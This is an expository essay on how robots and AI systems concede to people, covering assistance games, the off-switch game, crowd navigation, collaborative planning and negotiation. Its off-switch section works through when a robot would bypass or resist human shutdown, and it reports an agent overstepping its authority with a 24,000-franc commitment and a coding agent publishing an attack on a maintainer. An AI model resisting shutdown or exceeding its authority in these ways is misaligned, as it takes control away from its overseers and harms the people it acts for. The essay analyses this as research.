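- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

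At the start, the human observes θ and the robot does not, although both know how likely each value of θ was. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, so the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants and the human has a reason to teach it.

Sharing a human's reward function is different from copying the human's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot's objective to stay fixed on the human's reward while its estimate of that reward improves. If the robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should not start wanting coffee itself.

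This game is defined in a way that makes concession impossible. As in any situation of pure common interest, an outcome that is worse for one player is also worse for the other, so neither can give anything up for the other's sake.

The players can still do things that look like concessions. In one example from the CIRL paper, a human makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this might well conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but a robot that infers from this that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. She accepts 0.02 less at first to teach the robot her preferences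 and gains 4.1 later, so she is better off overall.

Assistance games were hard to solve at scale until recently. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method. AssistanceZero's developers demonstrated it in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about whether a machine will let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the robot moves first. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to both players.

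Suppose that, given the robot's information, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

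Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting, measured by the robot's own objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the human is rational, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of the benefit the robot expects from good actions the human allows (here 6) and the harm it expects the human to prevent (here 4). Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting.

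The robot gives nothing up by waiting, even with a 40% chance of being switched off, though its waiting may look like restraint. It is using the human as a source of information about its own objective, as a driver might stop to ask for directions.

If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. With a 10% error rate it is worth 5, and waiting is still the best choice. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting. At 50% it is worth only 1, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game in a similar way, with one probability for what the human prefers and another for whether the human acts rationally, before turning to several agents.

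Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if those overrides were random. In the paper's example, the second term is larger for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's use of an off switch is unlikely to improve on its decision.

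Certainty has a similar effect. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting for a faultless human are both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the human has a 10% chance of making a mistake, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot acts. If the action is really worth −10, the robot has then bypassed the person who could have corrected it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use.

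If designers force the robot to wait anyway, then at an error rate of 50%, both the robot and the human lose 1 by the robot's estimate. Waiting is therefore compliance rather than a concession, since the robot expects the human to lose from it too. Compliance may still be what the human needs when the robot's estimate is wrong.

A machine can also resist the human without having a separate objective. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the machine different information about the world. According to *The Oversight Game*, extensions of this kind show that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For instance, if only the machine has seen that an alarming action is safe, it may expect the human to stop the action even though it would benefit them both. So neither giving way nor resisting is reliable evidence that a machine has an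 objective of its own.

### Where a separate objective could come from

In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robots with the employees in economic models, who have their own desires from the start. They write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from designers' inability to describe the right reward function, because designers who could describe it could program it in. But there are at least three ways real systems can end up with objectives that differ from those of the people they deal with.

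The task people assign to a machine usually covers only part of what they want. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to get every test passing by noon, then keeps interrupting because she wants to understand the changes. The agent stops to explain and misses the deadline. The deadline was also hers, so like the user of the virus scanner, she has traded one of her own aims for another. The agent technically meets the definition of conceding, since it did worse on its task and she did better, but its part is closer to following a new instruction.

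Designers should want a system to have a task, since it does nothing useful without one, but they have less reason to want it to pursue that task regardless of the consequences. A machine with almost any fixed task has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. The off-switch paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earp and colleagues add that a system may need electricity, data or computing power to meet its goals, and that these needs could conflict with the user's. Letting the user interrupt or revise the task avoids much of this trouble, but it also leaves the machine with less to bargain for.

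The conflict is more substantial when the machine works for someone other than the person in front of it. An assistance game leaves no room for concession between the hospital and its robot, but the visitor in the corridor is not a player in that game. If the hospital cares only about fast deliveries, a robot that waits for the visitor makes a real concession in the way a lawyer does, and the hospital or a patient bears the loss. The CIRL paper mentions a possible extension where the robot serves a group of people with competing objectives. If the visitor belonged to that group, the robot would again have nothing of its own to concede, though its choices would still decide who in the group gave something up.

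Earp and colleagues describe most relationships with commercial AI as "layered" in this way, because the company that provides the system is also involved. They compare this to a nanny, who looks after a child but works for the parents. A companion chatbot that ends a late conversation so that its user can sleep may reduce the engagement its provider gets. The provider can also change what the system will give. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning users' sexual advances, some users were distressed by what must have seemed like a change in their partner's feelings.

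Designers can hardly avoid building systems that serve one person while dealing with others, and often they should want to. A delivery robot that dropped its errand for anyone who asked would be no use to the hospital. But a system that can concede on a principal's behalf can also concede too much. Yao recounts a case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, in which a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agreement would have benefited the organisers at his expense. So designers need to limit how much the system may give away, and the people it deals with need to know whom it works for.

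**A goal mislearned in training.** Designers who train a system do not write its goal into it directly. They reward certain behaviour, and the system may learn something that merely went along with the reward. Suppose a delivery robot trains in corridors where the quickest route always runs along the left-hand wall, and it learns to stay by the wall instead of learning to be quick. In a new building it keeps to the left even when this is slower and blocks people coming the other way. (Designers can also reward the wrong thing to begin with. The CIRL paper mentions an imagined vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.)

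If that robot moves away from the wall to let someone pass, it does worse on its learned goal so that the person does better. Of the three cases, this one best fits the definition of concession, because no designer, user or employer wanted the robot to stay by the wall and none of them loses when it moves. The case is also a counterexample to Strasser and Wilby's claim that a machine's ends come from its designer or user, although the robot did not choose this end either.

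Yet designers have more reason to remove this objective than any other. They gain nothing from a robot that bargains over a mistake, and one that gives way by leaving the wall whenever it meets somebody still has the wrong goal. Giving way may even make the fault harder to notice.

It can be hard to tell which kind of objective a system is acting on. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post. The agent may have been pursuing its assigned task far too hard, or it may have learned in training to fight rejections. The operator could fix the first problem with narrower instructions, but a learned habit might well persist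 despite them.

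## How do robots give way to people when they move?

When a robot has to get past somebody, software called a motion planner chooses where the robot goes and how fast. The planner gives each possible movement a penalty score and picks the movement with the lowest score, so designers can get a robot to give way by heavily penalizing movements that crowd people.

### Closeness, sight and surprise

A basic planner divides the floor into small squares, rules out the ones that contain walls or furniture, and finds the shortest path through the rest to the robot's goal. It treats a person as another obstacle. Because it considers only the length of the route, the robot may brush past someone's elbow or come up close behind them.

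Sisbot, Marin-Urias and colleagues (2007), in *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*, gave the squares three further costs:

- **Closeness.** Squares near a person cost more, and the cost fades to nothing with distance.
- **Sight.** Squares behind a person cost more than squares in front, because she would have to turn round to see the robot there.
- **Surprise.** Squares hidden from the person by an obstacle cost more, especially close to her, because a robot coming out from behind the obstacle would startle her.

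The planner combines these costs, using weights that the designers choose, and looks for the route with the lowest total.

In an invented example, a robot can cross a room by a 10-metre route that passes close behind someone sitting at a table, or by a 13-metre route that stays well away from her. The short route causes her 4 units of discomfort and the long one none. The planner scores each route as length + w × discomfort, where w is the weight given to her discomfort, and picks the route with the lowest score. If w is 0.5, the short route scores 12 and the long one 13, so the robot takes the short route. If w is 1, the short route scores 14, so the robot takes the long one.

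If a designer sets the weight to 1, the robot will travel up to one extra metre to spare a person one unit of discomfort. The designer chooses the weight before the robot encounters anyone, and it is the same whether a person likes having the robot around or is afraid of it.

Staying in sight can also help a robot do its task. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for a simulated kitchen where the person sees only 120 degrees of the room and learns of a change only by seeing it. With a planner that doesn't account for this, the robot puts an onion on the chopping board without the person noticing. With the new planner, the robot first walks alongside the person for three time steps so that she sees what it is carrying. The robot gives nothing up by making this detour, because its objective is to finish the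 shared job in as few steps as possible and being seen helps with that.

Recent planners use weighted costs too, though many of them plan only a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues use the cost

J = a_g J_g + a_d J_d + a_o J_o,

where J_g grows with the robot's distance from its goal, J_d with its intrusion into people's personal space, and J_o penalises leaving the work area. The three a's are the weights.

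The experiment put two people and a robot in a square 3.5 metres across, at one site in Michigan and one in Toulouse. The people built towers of blocks on small tables while the robot drove from table to table. The final data covered 80 people, who each worked with five versions of the robot. The versions differed in how they predicted people's movements, and one did not perceive people at all.

That blind robot took the most direct paths and reached the most goals per second. It also scored higher on team productivity, which counts the robot's goals and the person's equally, than both versions that assumed people would cooperate. This is an argument against considerate robots only if a robot's visit to a table is worth as much as a person's progress on a tower. The same problem arose at the doorway, where mutual concession saved time overall only if the robot's time counted.

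In all the versions, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people also reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly. So in a tight space, either the robot or the person usually has to give something up, and the weights help determine which one does.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner that is careful about people can still fail in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Frozone* (2020) defines freezing as a state in which every velocity (speed and direction) available to the robot might lead to a collision. People get through the same crowds without much trouble, so a safe path usually exists.

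A robot can get stuck in a crowd if it is unsure where people will walk. It has to keep clear of everywhere each person might be in three seconds, and these areas soon cover the floor. Several research groups therefore worked on better forecasts of individual walkers, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that robots would still get stuck even with perfect forecasts.

The argument starts from the expected cost of a robot path f_R:

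J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df.

Here f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people, z is what the robot has observed, p is the probability of those paths, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, the integral reduces to the value of c for one path through n fixed tracks. Each extra person adds a track while the floor stays the same size, so c keeps rising even for the best path. Uncertainty raises the integral further, because each person could then be in more places on the floor.

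Because p contains the people's paths but not the robot's, the robot plans as if everyone would walk the same way whether it was there or not. It therefore finds no way past three friends walking side by side down a corridor, although they would move closer together to let somebody through. In one cafeteria run, a robot planning this way moved so far out of people's way that it hit the wall.

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people will always adjust to the robot's path. The robot then never freezes, but it has no reason to give way either. Trautman warns that such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

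The remedy is to plan on the expectation that people will make some room and that the robot will too. Kruse and colleagues (2010), in *Exploiting Human Cooperation in Human-Centered Robot Navigation*, started from the observation that people are not randomly moving objects and can deliberately let a robot pass. Their planner takes this into account. Trautman's version treats the robot as one more walker in the crowd and asks which set of paths, for everybody at once, is most probable. It multiplies together the probabilities of each walker's own path, and then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

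1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need and α sets how strongly crowding counts. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Sets of paths that run into each other therefore become very improbable, and the most probable set is one in which the paths bend around each other. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, observes what people do, and works everything out again.

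How far each walker moves aside depends on how predictable its path is. If two walkers have to move apart by a given amount, and each one's path varies around its expected line according to a normal distribution, the most probable outcome is that each moves aside in proportion to its variance. Two equally variable walkers share the detour equally, while a robot that meets a person whose path varies much less than its own does most of the moving.

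*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. It wore a sun hat and had a tablet for a face so that people would notice it. The team recorded 488 runs over about three months. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither the robot nor the person was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot.

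| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Expects mutual adjustment | 89 | 28% |
| Expects mutual adjustment and models people's likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner that predicted each person separately often made the robot creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. The team also tried a simple reactive planner that drove the robot straight towards the goal and slowed it down whenever a collision was likely. This planner was always safe, but the robot stopped making progress once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

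A drop from 63% to 19% is large enough that I wouldn't put it down to the operator's judgement.

The operator decided when to stop the robot, though, and had to stay within a few metres of it, which probably affected how people behaved. The experiment also measured only safety and time to the goal, so the figures do not show how much the people gave way and how much the robot did.

The robot's expectation that both sides will adjust is only a starting assumption. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the evidence that she will not move eventually outweighs that assumption, and the robot goes round her. *Frozone* does not make the assumption at all. Its planner identifies pedestrians who are likely to box the robot in and steers away from the area around them early, so the robot makes the whole detour. The planner is meant for moderately dense crowds, of up to one person per square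 metre, and *Frozone* describes freezing as hard to avoid in denser crowds unless people help.

A robot and a person can adjust to each other and still make no progress. In one cafeteria run, a diner began inspecting the robot, which stopped and turned on the spot to find a clear direction. The diner moved round with it, staying in front.

### Half each

Another family of methods builds the sharing into a formula. *CARE* (2026) describes these methods as distributing the responsibility for avoiding collisions among the agents involved. The best known is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, which van den Berg, Guy and colleagues set out in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Each agent repeats the following steps many times a second:

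1. It observes the other agent's position, size and velocity, and subtracts the other's velocity from its own to get their relative velocity.
2. It works out which relative velocities would make the two collide within a set time, such as five seconds. Engineers call this set the velocity obstacle.
3. If the current relative velocity is in that set, it finds u, the smallest change that would bring it out.
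4. It takes on half of that change. If its current velocity is v_A, its new velocity v has to satisfy (v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0, where n is the direction pointing straight out of the set at the edge that u reaches.
5. Among the velocities that meet this condition for every neighbour, it chooses the one closest to the velocity it would prefer.

The other agent does the same sums from its own side, gets −u and takes on the other half. They don't need to communicate.

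Suppose a robot and a person move straight towards each other, each at 1 m/s. Their centres are 4 metres apart and must stay at least 0.8 metres apart as they pass. The closing speed is 2 m/s, so the smallest change in their relative velocity that avoids a collision is 2 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.4 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. If each changes velocity by 0.2 m/s, in opposite directions, they just clear each other.

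If the person doesn't move aside at all, the robot's 0.2 m/s is not enough. Their centres would pass about 0.4 metres apart, half the distance they need, so they would collide. The robot detects the shortfall the next time it runs the calculation, but again corrects only half of it. That adds roughly 0.1 m/s, then 0.05, and so on. The real amounts are slightly larger, because a sideways step achieves less when there is less time left. The robot gradually makes nearly the whole change itself. This works with fast updates and 4 metres to spare, but it may not if the person comes round a corner at the last moment.

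If the robot took on the full 0.4 m/s from the start, it would be safe whatever the person did. But if she also took her half, they would change velocity by 0.6 m/s between them when 0.4 was enough. If both took on the full change, each would find its original course clear again, return to it, and have to swerve once more, as people do when they meet in corridors. Taking half each prevents this repeated swerving as long as both follow the rule.

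People do not follow the rule. Trautman and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind, reciprocal velocity obstacles, and judged it unsuitable for the cafeteria, partly because noisy tracking made the robot so erratic that it did not respond to a lone person walking directly at it, and partly because the method assumes that everyone chooses velocities in the same prescribed way. Stratton and colleagues found that people did significantly less than the robot to avoid collisions at both study sites.

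### Learning a partner's habits

Factory robots often work beside the same person on the same job, so their planners can use what they know about that person. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) reports an early experiment on this. People placed screws on a table while a robot arm simulated sealing them. Each participant worked both with an arm that took the shortest path and with one that predicted where the person would reach and planned around it.

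With the human-aware arm, people finished the task 5.57% faster and stayed 15.1% further from the robot. People and the robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle. People also felt safer and were more satisfied with the robot as a teammate.

The human-aware arm took a longer path than it needed to, but the work was finished sooner. If the robot's objective was to finish the job quickly, keeping out of the person's way involved no sacrifice. Some robot behavior that looks like a sacrifice for people is therefore just better planning.

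The same is true of a more recent experiment. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 32 people prepare and paint a workpiece with a robot arm. The robot fetched paint from trays on the left and right while the person fixed the piece in a vice. The experimenters trained half the participants to do this with the left hand and half with the right, and half to paint quickly and half slowly. Each participant then did seven rounds with each of four systems, which learned the person's movements, their speed, both or neither.

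The robot stayed significantly farther from people when it learned their movements, and learning their speed significantly reduced the time lost. Participants preferred the systems that learned their movements, and with those systems they agreed less strongly that the robot got in their way.

The planner minimises total time plus a closeness penalty weighted by γ, along with a term that encourages it to try different ways of dividing the work in early rounds. Cuellar and colleagues show the effect of γ when the robot does not yet know which hand a left-handed person will use. At γ = 12, the arm may get in her way. At 25, it takes a slower path that avoids her, and at 85 it waits until she has finished. Once the robot has learned that she uses her left hand, it visits the left tray first, while she is busy elsewhere. This keeps it away from her without losing time, so neither has to concede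 anything.

That works only because the robot can change the order. In another version of the task, it has to visit the right tray first. The robot can then use what it knows about her left hand to predict the conflict but not to remove it, and at γ = 12 the arm takes a slower path to keep clear of her. Learning therefore removes only the concessions that the robot made out of ignorance, and it still has to give way when there is a real conflict.

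### Waiting for a delayed partner

Some robots learn to wait without anyone writing a term for it into their objective. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, trained pairs of robots to spread a tablecloth, spread a bed throw, collect laundry and carry a painting. No person took part as a partner in the final tests. The robots did not exchange messages, so each had to judge the other's progress from its own cameras and sensors.

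Robots that had learned their parts separately did badly. Each could do its own part but followed its own timing. When the experimenters paused one robot halfway through spreading a tablecloth, the other kept pulling until its partner lost its grip.

Qiu and colleagues trained the pair in three stages instead. Robot A first learned the task from demonstrations in which a helpful human held the other side. Robot B then learned from a human operator who controlled it while it worked with the trained robot A. Finally, both robots worked together, and the operator stepped in to correct robot A when coordination started to break down, for instance by making it slow down or wait. These corrections took up only about 8% to 13% of the time in those runs.

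| Task | Yielded or waited when it should have: trained separately | Trained in three stages | Task success: trained separately | Trained in three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed throw | 26.7% | 68.3% | 23.3% | 53.3% |
| Tablecloth | 46.7% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Laundry | 31.7% | 71.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Painting | 34.4% | 68.9% | 33.3% | 56.7% |

Both methods used the same number of demonstrations for each robot, so the improvement did not come from extra data. The robots still failed to yield or wait in about three out of ten cases, and Qiu and colleagues warn that too much correction could teach them to wait unnecessarily.

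Unlike the robot that always waited at the doorway, robot A responds to its partner. It slows down because robot B is behind, and carries on when B catches up. But robot A cannot spread a tablecloth alone, and pulling harder only ruins the job, so it concedes nothing by waiting.

### Concession or rule?

The robot that goes round the seated person travels 13 metres instead of 10. The extra 3 metres are a concession if the robot's objective is only to finish its errand, but not if its objective is the whole weighted sum, just as the robot that minimised total delay at the doorway conceded nothing.

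The second reading seems better for most of these robots. Their designers usually write the errand and people's comfort as separate terms in the robot's objective, and somebody wants the errand done. If a hospital gives comfort more weight, its parcels arrive later, and it can measure the delay. The loss is real, but the hospital bears it, and the designer agreed to it in advance.

The weight is fixed, but the robot's behaviour still changes with what the person does. Suppose the seated person pulls in her chair to make room, which cuts the discomfort of the short route from 4 units to 1. At a weight of 1, the route's total falls from 14 to 11, so the robot takes it. She has given up some comfort, and the robot has given up nothing in return. If she had pushed her chair further out instead, the robot would have gone round.

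With both the crowd planner and ORCA, a person who walks straight ahead and never adjusts tends to get nearly all the room, because the robot makes whatever adjustments she doesn't. This is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but it rewards people for not giving way, which makes the robot exploitable in the sense used earlier.

The robot also responds to where the person is and how she is moving, not really to what she gives up. If she pulled in her chair only to reach her soup, the robot would take the same short route. To respond to a concession, it would have to estimate what she would have done to suit herself, compare that with what she did, and let the difference affect how much it gives in return. The crowd planner does part of this by modeling where people would probably walk, but it uses the model to find a way through, not to decide how much to give way in return.

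A weighted cost is therefore best described as a rule for making concessions. The robot's principal gives something up, and how much depends on the situation, but the rule never changes in response to what the other person concedes.

Some of this would be easy to change. Cuellar and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by, and they suggest letting the robot adjust γ to each person by asking or watching them. Such a robot would give more room to people who mind its being close, but how much room it gave them would not depend on whether they also made way for it.

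## Can a person and a machine settle in real time how much each gives up?

Some systems estimate how much their partner is conceding as the task goes on and adjust their own concessions in response, rather than putting a fixed weight on people's comfort as other planners do. Perhaps surprisingly, a partner who concedes more sometimes gets less in return.

### A guide robot that negotiates by touch

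*Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories* (Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann, 2022) presents a planner for HoLLiE, a humanoid robot meant to walk hospital patients to examination rooms. The patient leans on a rest on the robot's forearm, so the two can't take separate paths. Both are heading for the same room, but the robot keeps to the right of the corridor, while the patient may want to cut the corner.

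They could negotiate over whole routes, but the patient would then have to describe a route in advance. Schneider and colleagues have them negotiate over short movements instead. Each movement consists of a speed and a rate of turning, and lasts one second in the simulation. The robot repeats these steps as it walks:

1. It works out the movement it would make if it ignored the patient, by scoring the possible movements on effort and on distance from its planned path.
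2. A sensor in its shoulder measures the force between the two of them, which the robot reads like a joystick. A forward push asks it to speed up, and a push to the left asks it to turn left. The movement that the force asks for is the patient's offer. Negotiation starts only if the force passes a threshold.
3. It gives every movement between its own choice and the patient's a utility from 0 to 1, with its own choice at 1. Its concession is the utility it gives up, so making a movement worth 0.7 is a concession of 0.3.
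4. It estimates the patient's concession from changes in the force. If the force falls although the robot has not moved towards the patient, the patient must have given way, and the robot records −2. If the force falls while the robot is giving way too, it records −1. A steady force counts as 0, a force that grows while the robot holds its course as +1, and one that grows even though the robot is giving way as +2.
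5. It adds up these scores over the last l steps to get M. If M is negative, the robot concedes nothing. Otherwise, at the highest sensitivity setting, it concedes (M / 2l)².
6. It accepts the patient's offer if that is worth more to it than the movement it would propose next. If not, it makes its own proposal.

When l is 5, M ranges from −10 to 10. A patient who scores 5 gets a concession of 0.25, and one who scores 10 gets 1, the largest possible.

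Negotiation theorists usually bring about agreement by setting a deadline, with each party asking for less as the deadline approaches. Some shared decisions have a natural deadline, such as when a driver and an automated car must agree which way to swerve before they hit an obstacle. A walk down a corridor has none, and Schneider and colleagues expected an artificial one to feel unintuitive and to need a different setting for each patient. Ordinary tit-for-tat, in which each party copies the other's last move, doesn't guarantee agreement because two stubborn parties would both stay stubborn.

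Their alternative, "reciprocal tit-for-tat", reverses the usual rule, so the robot yields more when the patient yields less. If the patient never yields, the robot makes the movement the patient wants after at most l steps, so the two always reach an agreement. The name is confusing because reciprocating normally means giving more to someone who gives more.

Schneider and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, with three kinds of patient. The distances are averages over the whole walk.

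| Simulated patient | Robot's average concession (0 to 1) | Patient's distance from own path | Robot's distance from own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0.543 | 0.098 m | 0.345 m |
| Yields a little | 0.428 | 0.235 m | 0.277 m |
| Yields a lot | 0.284 | 0.578 m | 0.083 m |

The lead shifts smoothly from the patient in the first row to the robot in the last, and in the middle row they share the detour almost equally. But each simulated patient was willing to concede a fixed amount, whatever the robot did. Only the robot adjusted, so the simulation does not show two parties settling their concessions together.

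Real patients may also push for reasons unrelated to where they want to go, and Schneider and colleagues say that researchers still need to check how reliably the force expresses a person's wishes. Someone who has just had hip surgery might stop pushing because she is tired, and the planner would treat that as a concession and take the lead. The frailest patients would then probably get their way least often, even though the developers justify the design partly by the patient's right to self-determination.

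### Guiding the people who adapt

A robot can also use early disagreements to find out whether insisting is worthwhile. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, give the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot should ideally face the door so that it can use its forward sensor to see where they are going, but a person who does not know this may prefer that it face away.

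Their model assumes that a person who sees the robot trying a different strategy switches to it with some probability α, which they call adaptability. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at once. The robot doesn't know α, so it starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely and updates after each move. If the person sticks to her own strategy once when she could have switched, the estimated chance that she will switch next time falls from 50% to 25%. If she does so again, it falls to about 17%. (These figures leave out a small allowance that the model makes for random moves.)

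The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward for the team. In an invented example, facing the door earns 10 points, facing away earns 8, and each step of disagreement subtracts 0.5. Insisting for one more step gains 2 points if the person switches and loses 0.5 if she doesn't, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance that she switches is above 20%. The robot would insist at 50% and at 25%, and give in at 17%.

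Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to rotate a table and watched videos of the result. When the person and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move. The experimenters started the table at an angle that made the worse position look closer, and excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's strategy. One version of the robot always insisted on its strategy, so everyone who worked with it had to switch. Another learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. Of the people who worked with that version, 26% ended up using the better strategy, compared with 57% of those who worked with the robot that estimated adaptability.

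People rated this robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though they were no more satisfied with it. They also rated its trustworthiness and the collaboration no worse than they did for the robot that learned preferences. So a robot can apparently push for its own strategy without losing people's trust if it gives in to those who resist, at least in a button-clicking task that lasts a few minutes.

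When the robot gave in to people who refused to adapt, most of them refused again later. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people who had come to trust the robot to become more willing to follow it. When 43 people repeated the task, trust rose among those who had refused to adapt, but only 13% of them switched the second time. In another study, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had not adapted in the first task, 79% did not adapt in the second either. One explained that the robot "would eventually figure it out", so "I stood my ground". Only half of those who had adapted while carrying the table did so again in the hallway.

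Like the robot that gave in over which bottle to pick up, this robot concedes nothing when it gives in over the table, because it works towards a single reward for the team. The person who switches may not be conceding either, if all she wanted was to get the table out.

In the hallway, by contrast, the experimenters deliberately created a conflict by asking people which side they preferred and then giving the robot a higher reward for taking that side. The side itself was no better for the person. The reward was still nominally the team's, but the robot was in effect competing with the person for the same half of the corridor.

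### Bargaining with words

Games with points make it much easier to give two players separate objectives. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 points in a round if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. A player who cooperates gives up the chance of 5 points and, over many rounds, can choose whether to cooperate based on what the other player does.

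Crandall and colleagues compared 25 existing algorithms on 144 types of two-player game. The best was S++, which starts by computing a range of strategies from the rules of the game. Some offer the partner a particular compromise, such as taking turns at the higher payoff, and some of these also punish a partner who breaks the arrangement. S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it expects to be able to get. It considers only strategies that could reach that level, follows one of them for a few rounds, and then moves its aspiration towards what it actually earned:

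new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff,

where m is the number of rounds and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the aspiration changes. If λᵐ is 0.9, the old aspiration is 3 and the average payoff is 1, the new aspiration is 2.8. Disappointing results therefore make S++ willing to settle for less.

S++ worked well with other algorithms but did not reliably cooperate with people. In an early test with four games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people did not cooperate reliably either. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ needed "cheap talk", messages that are free to send and do not bind the sender. They added it to S++ and called the result S#.

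S# chooses from a fixed set of messages to propose plans, threaten, praise and forgive. The messages follow from the strategy it is using, so it normally does what it announces. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favors strategies that fit the proposal, as long as they meet its aspiration. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who keeps breaking promises.

In the main study, 66 people played three games against each other or against S#, without knowing which. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Many players could not tell whether their partner was human, even though S# made more threats and gave less praise than people did.

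Pairs of S# programs did better still, cooperating almost 100% of the time by the end, against about 60% for people, according to CSIRO's *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans*. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was working, and nearly always earned less as a result. Crandall told BYU News that about half of the people also lied at some point, whereas the researchers had programmed S# not to lie. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if everyone had been loyal and kept their word.

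In the doorway example, meeting in the middle was better than taking turns, but the work also includes a game where taking turns is better. Two players divide nine blocks, and the obvious equal split gives each of them 18 points. If one takes the best set, the scores are 40 and 10, so players who take turns at this average 25 each. An early version of S# earned substantially more with human partners when it could send them messages, even though it could not respond to theirs. Working out whose turn it is to concede takes some communication, and a robot in a corridor may not have time for that.

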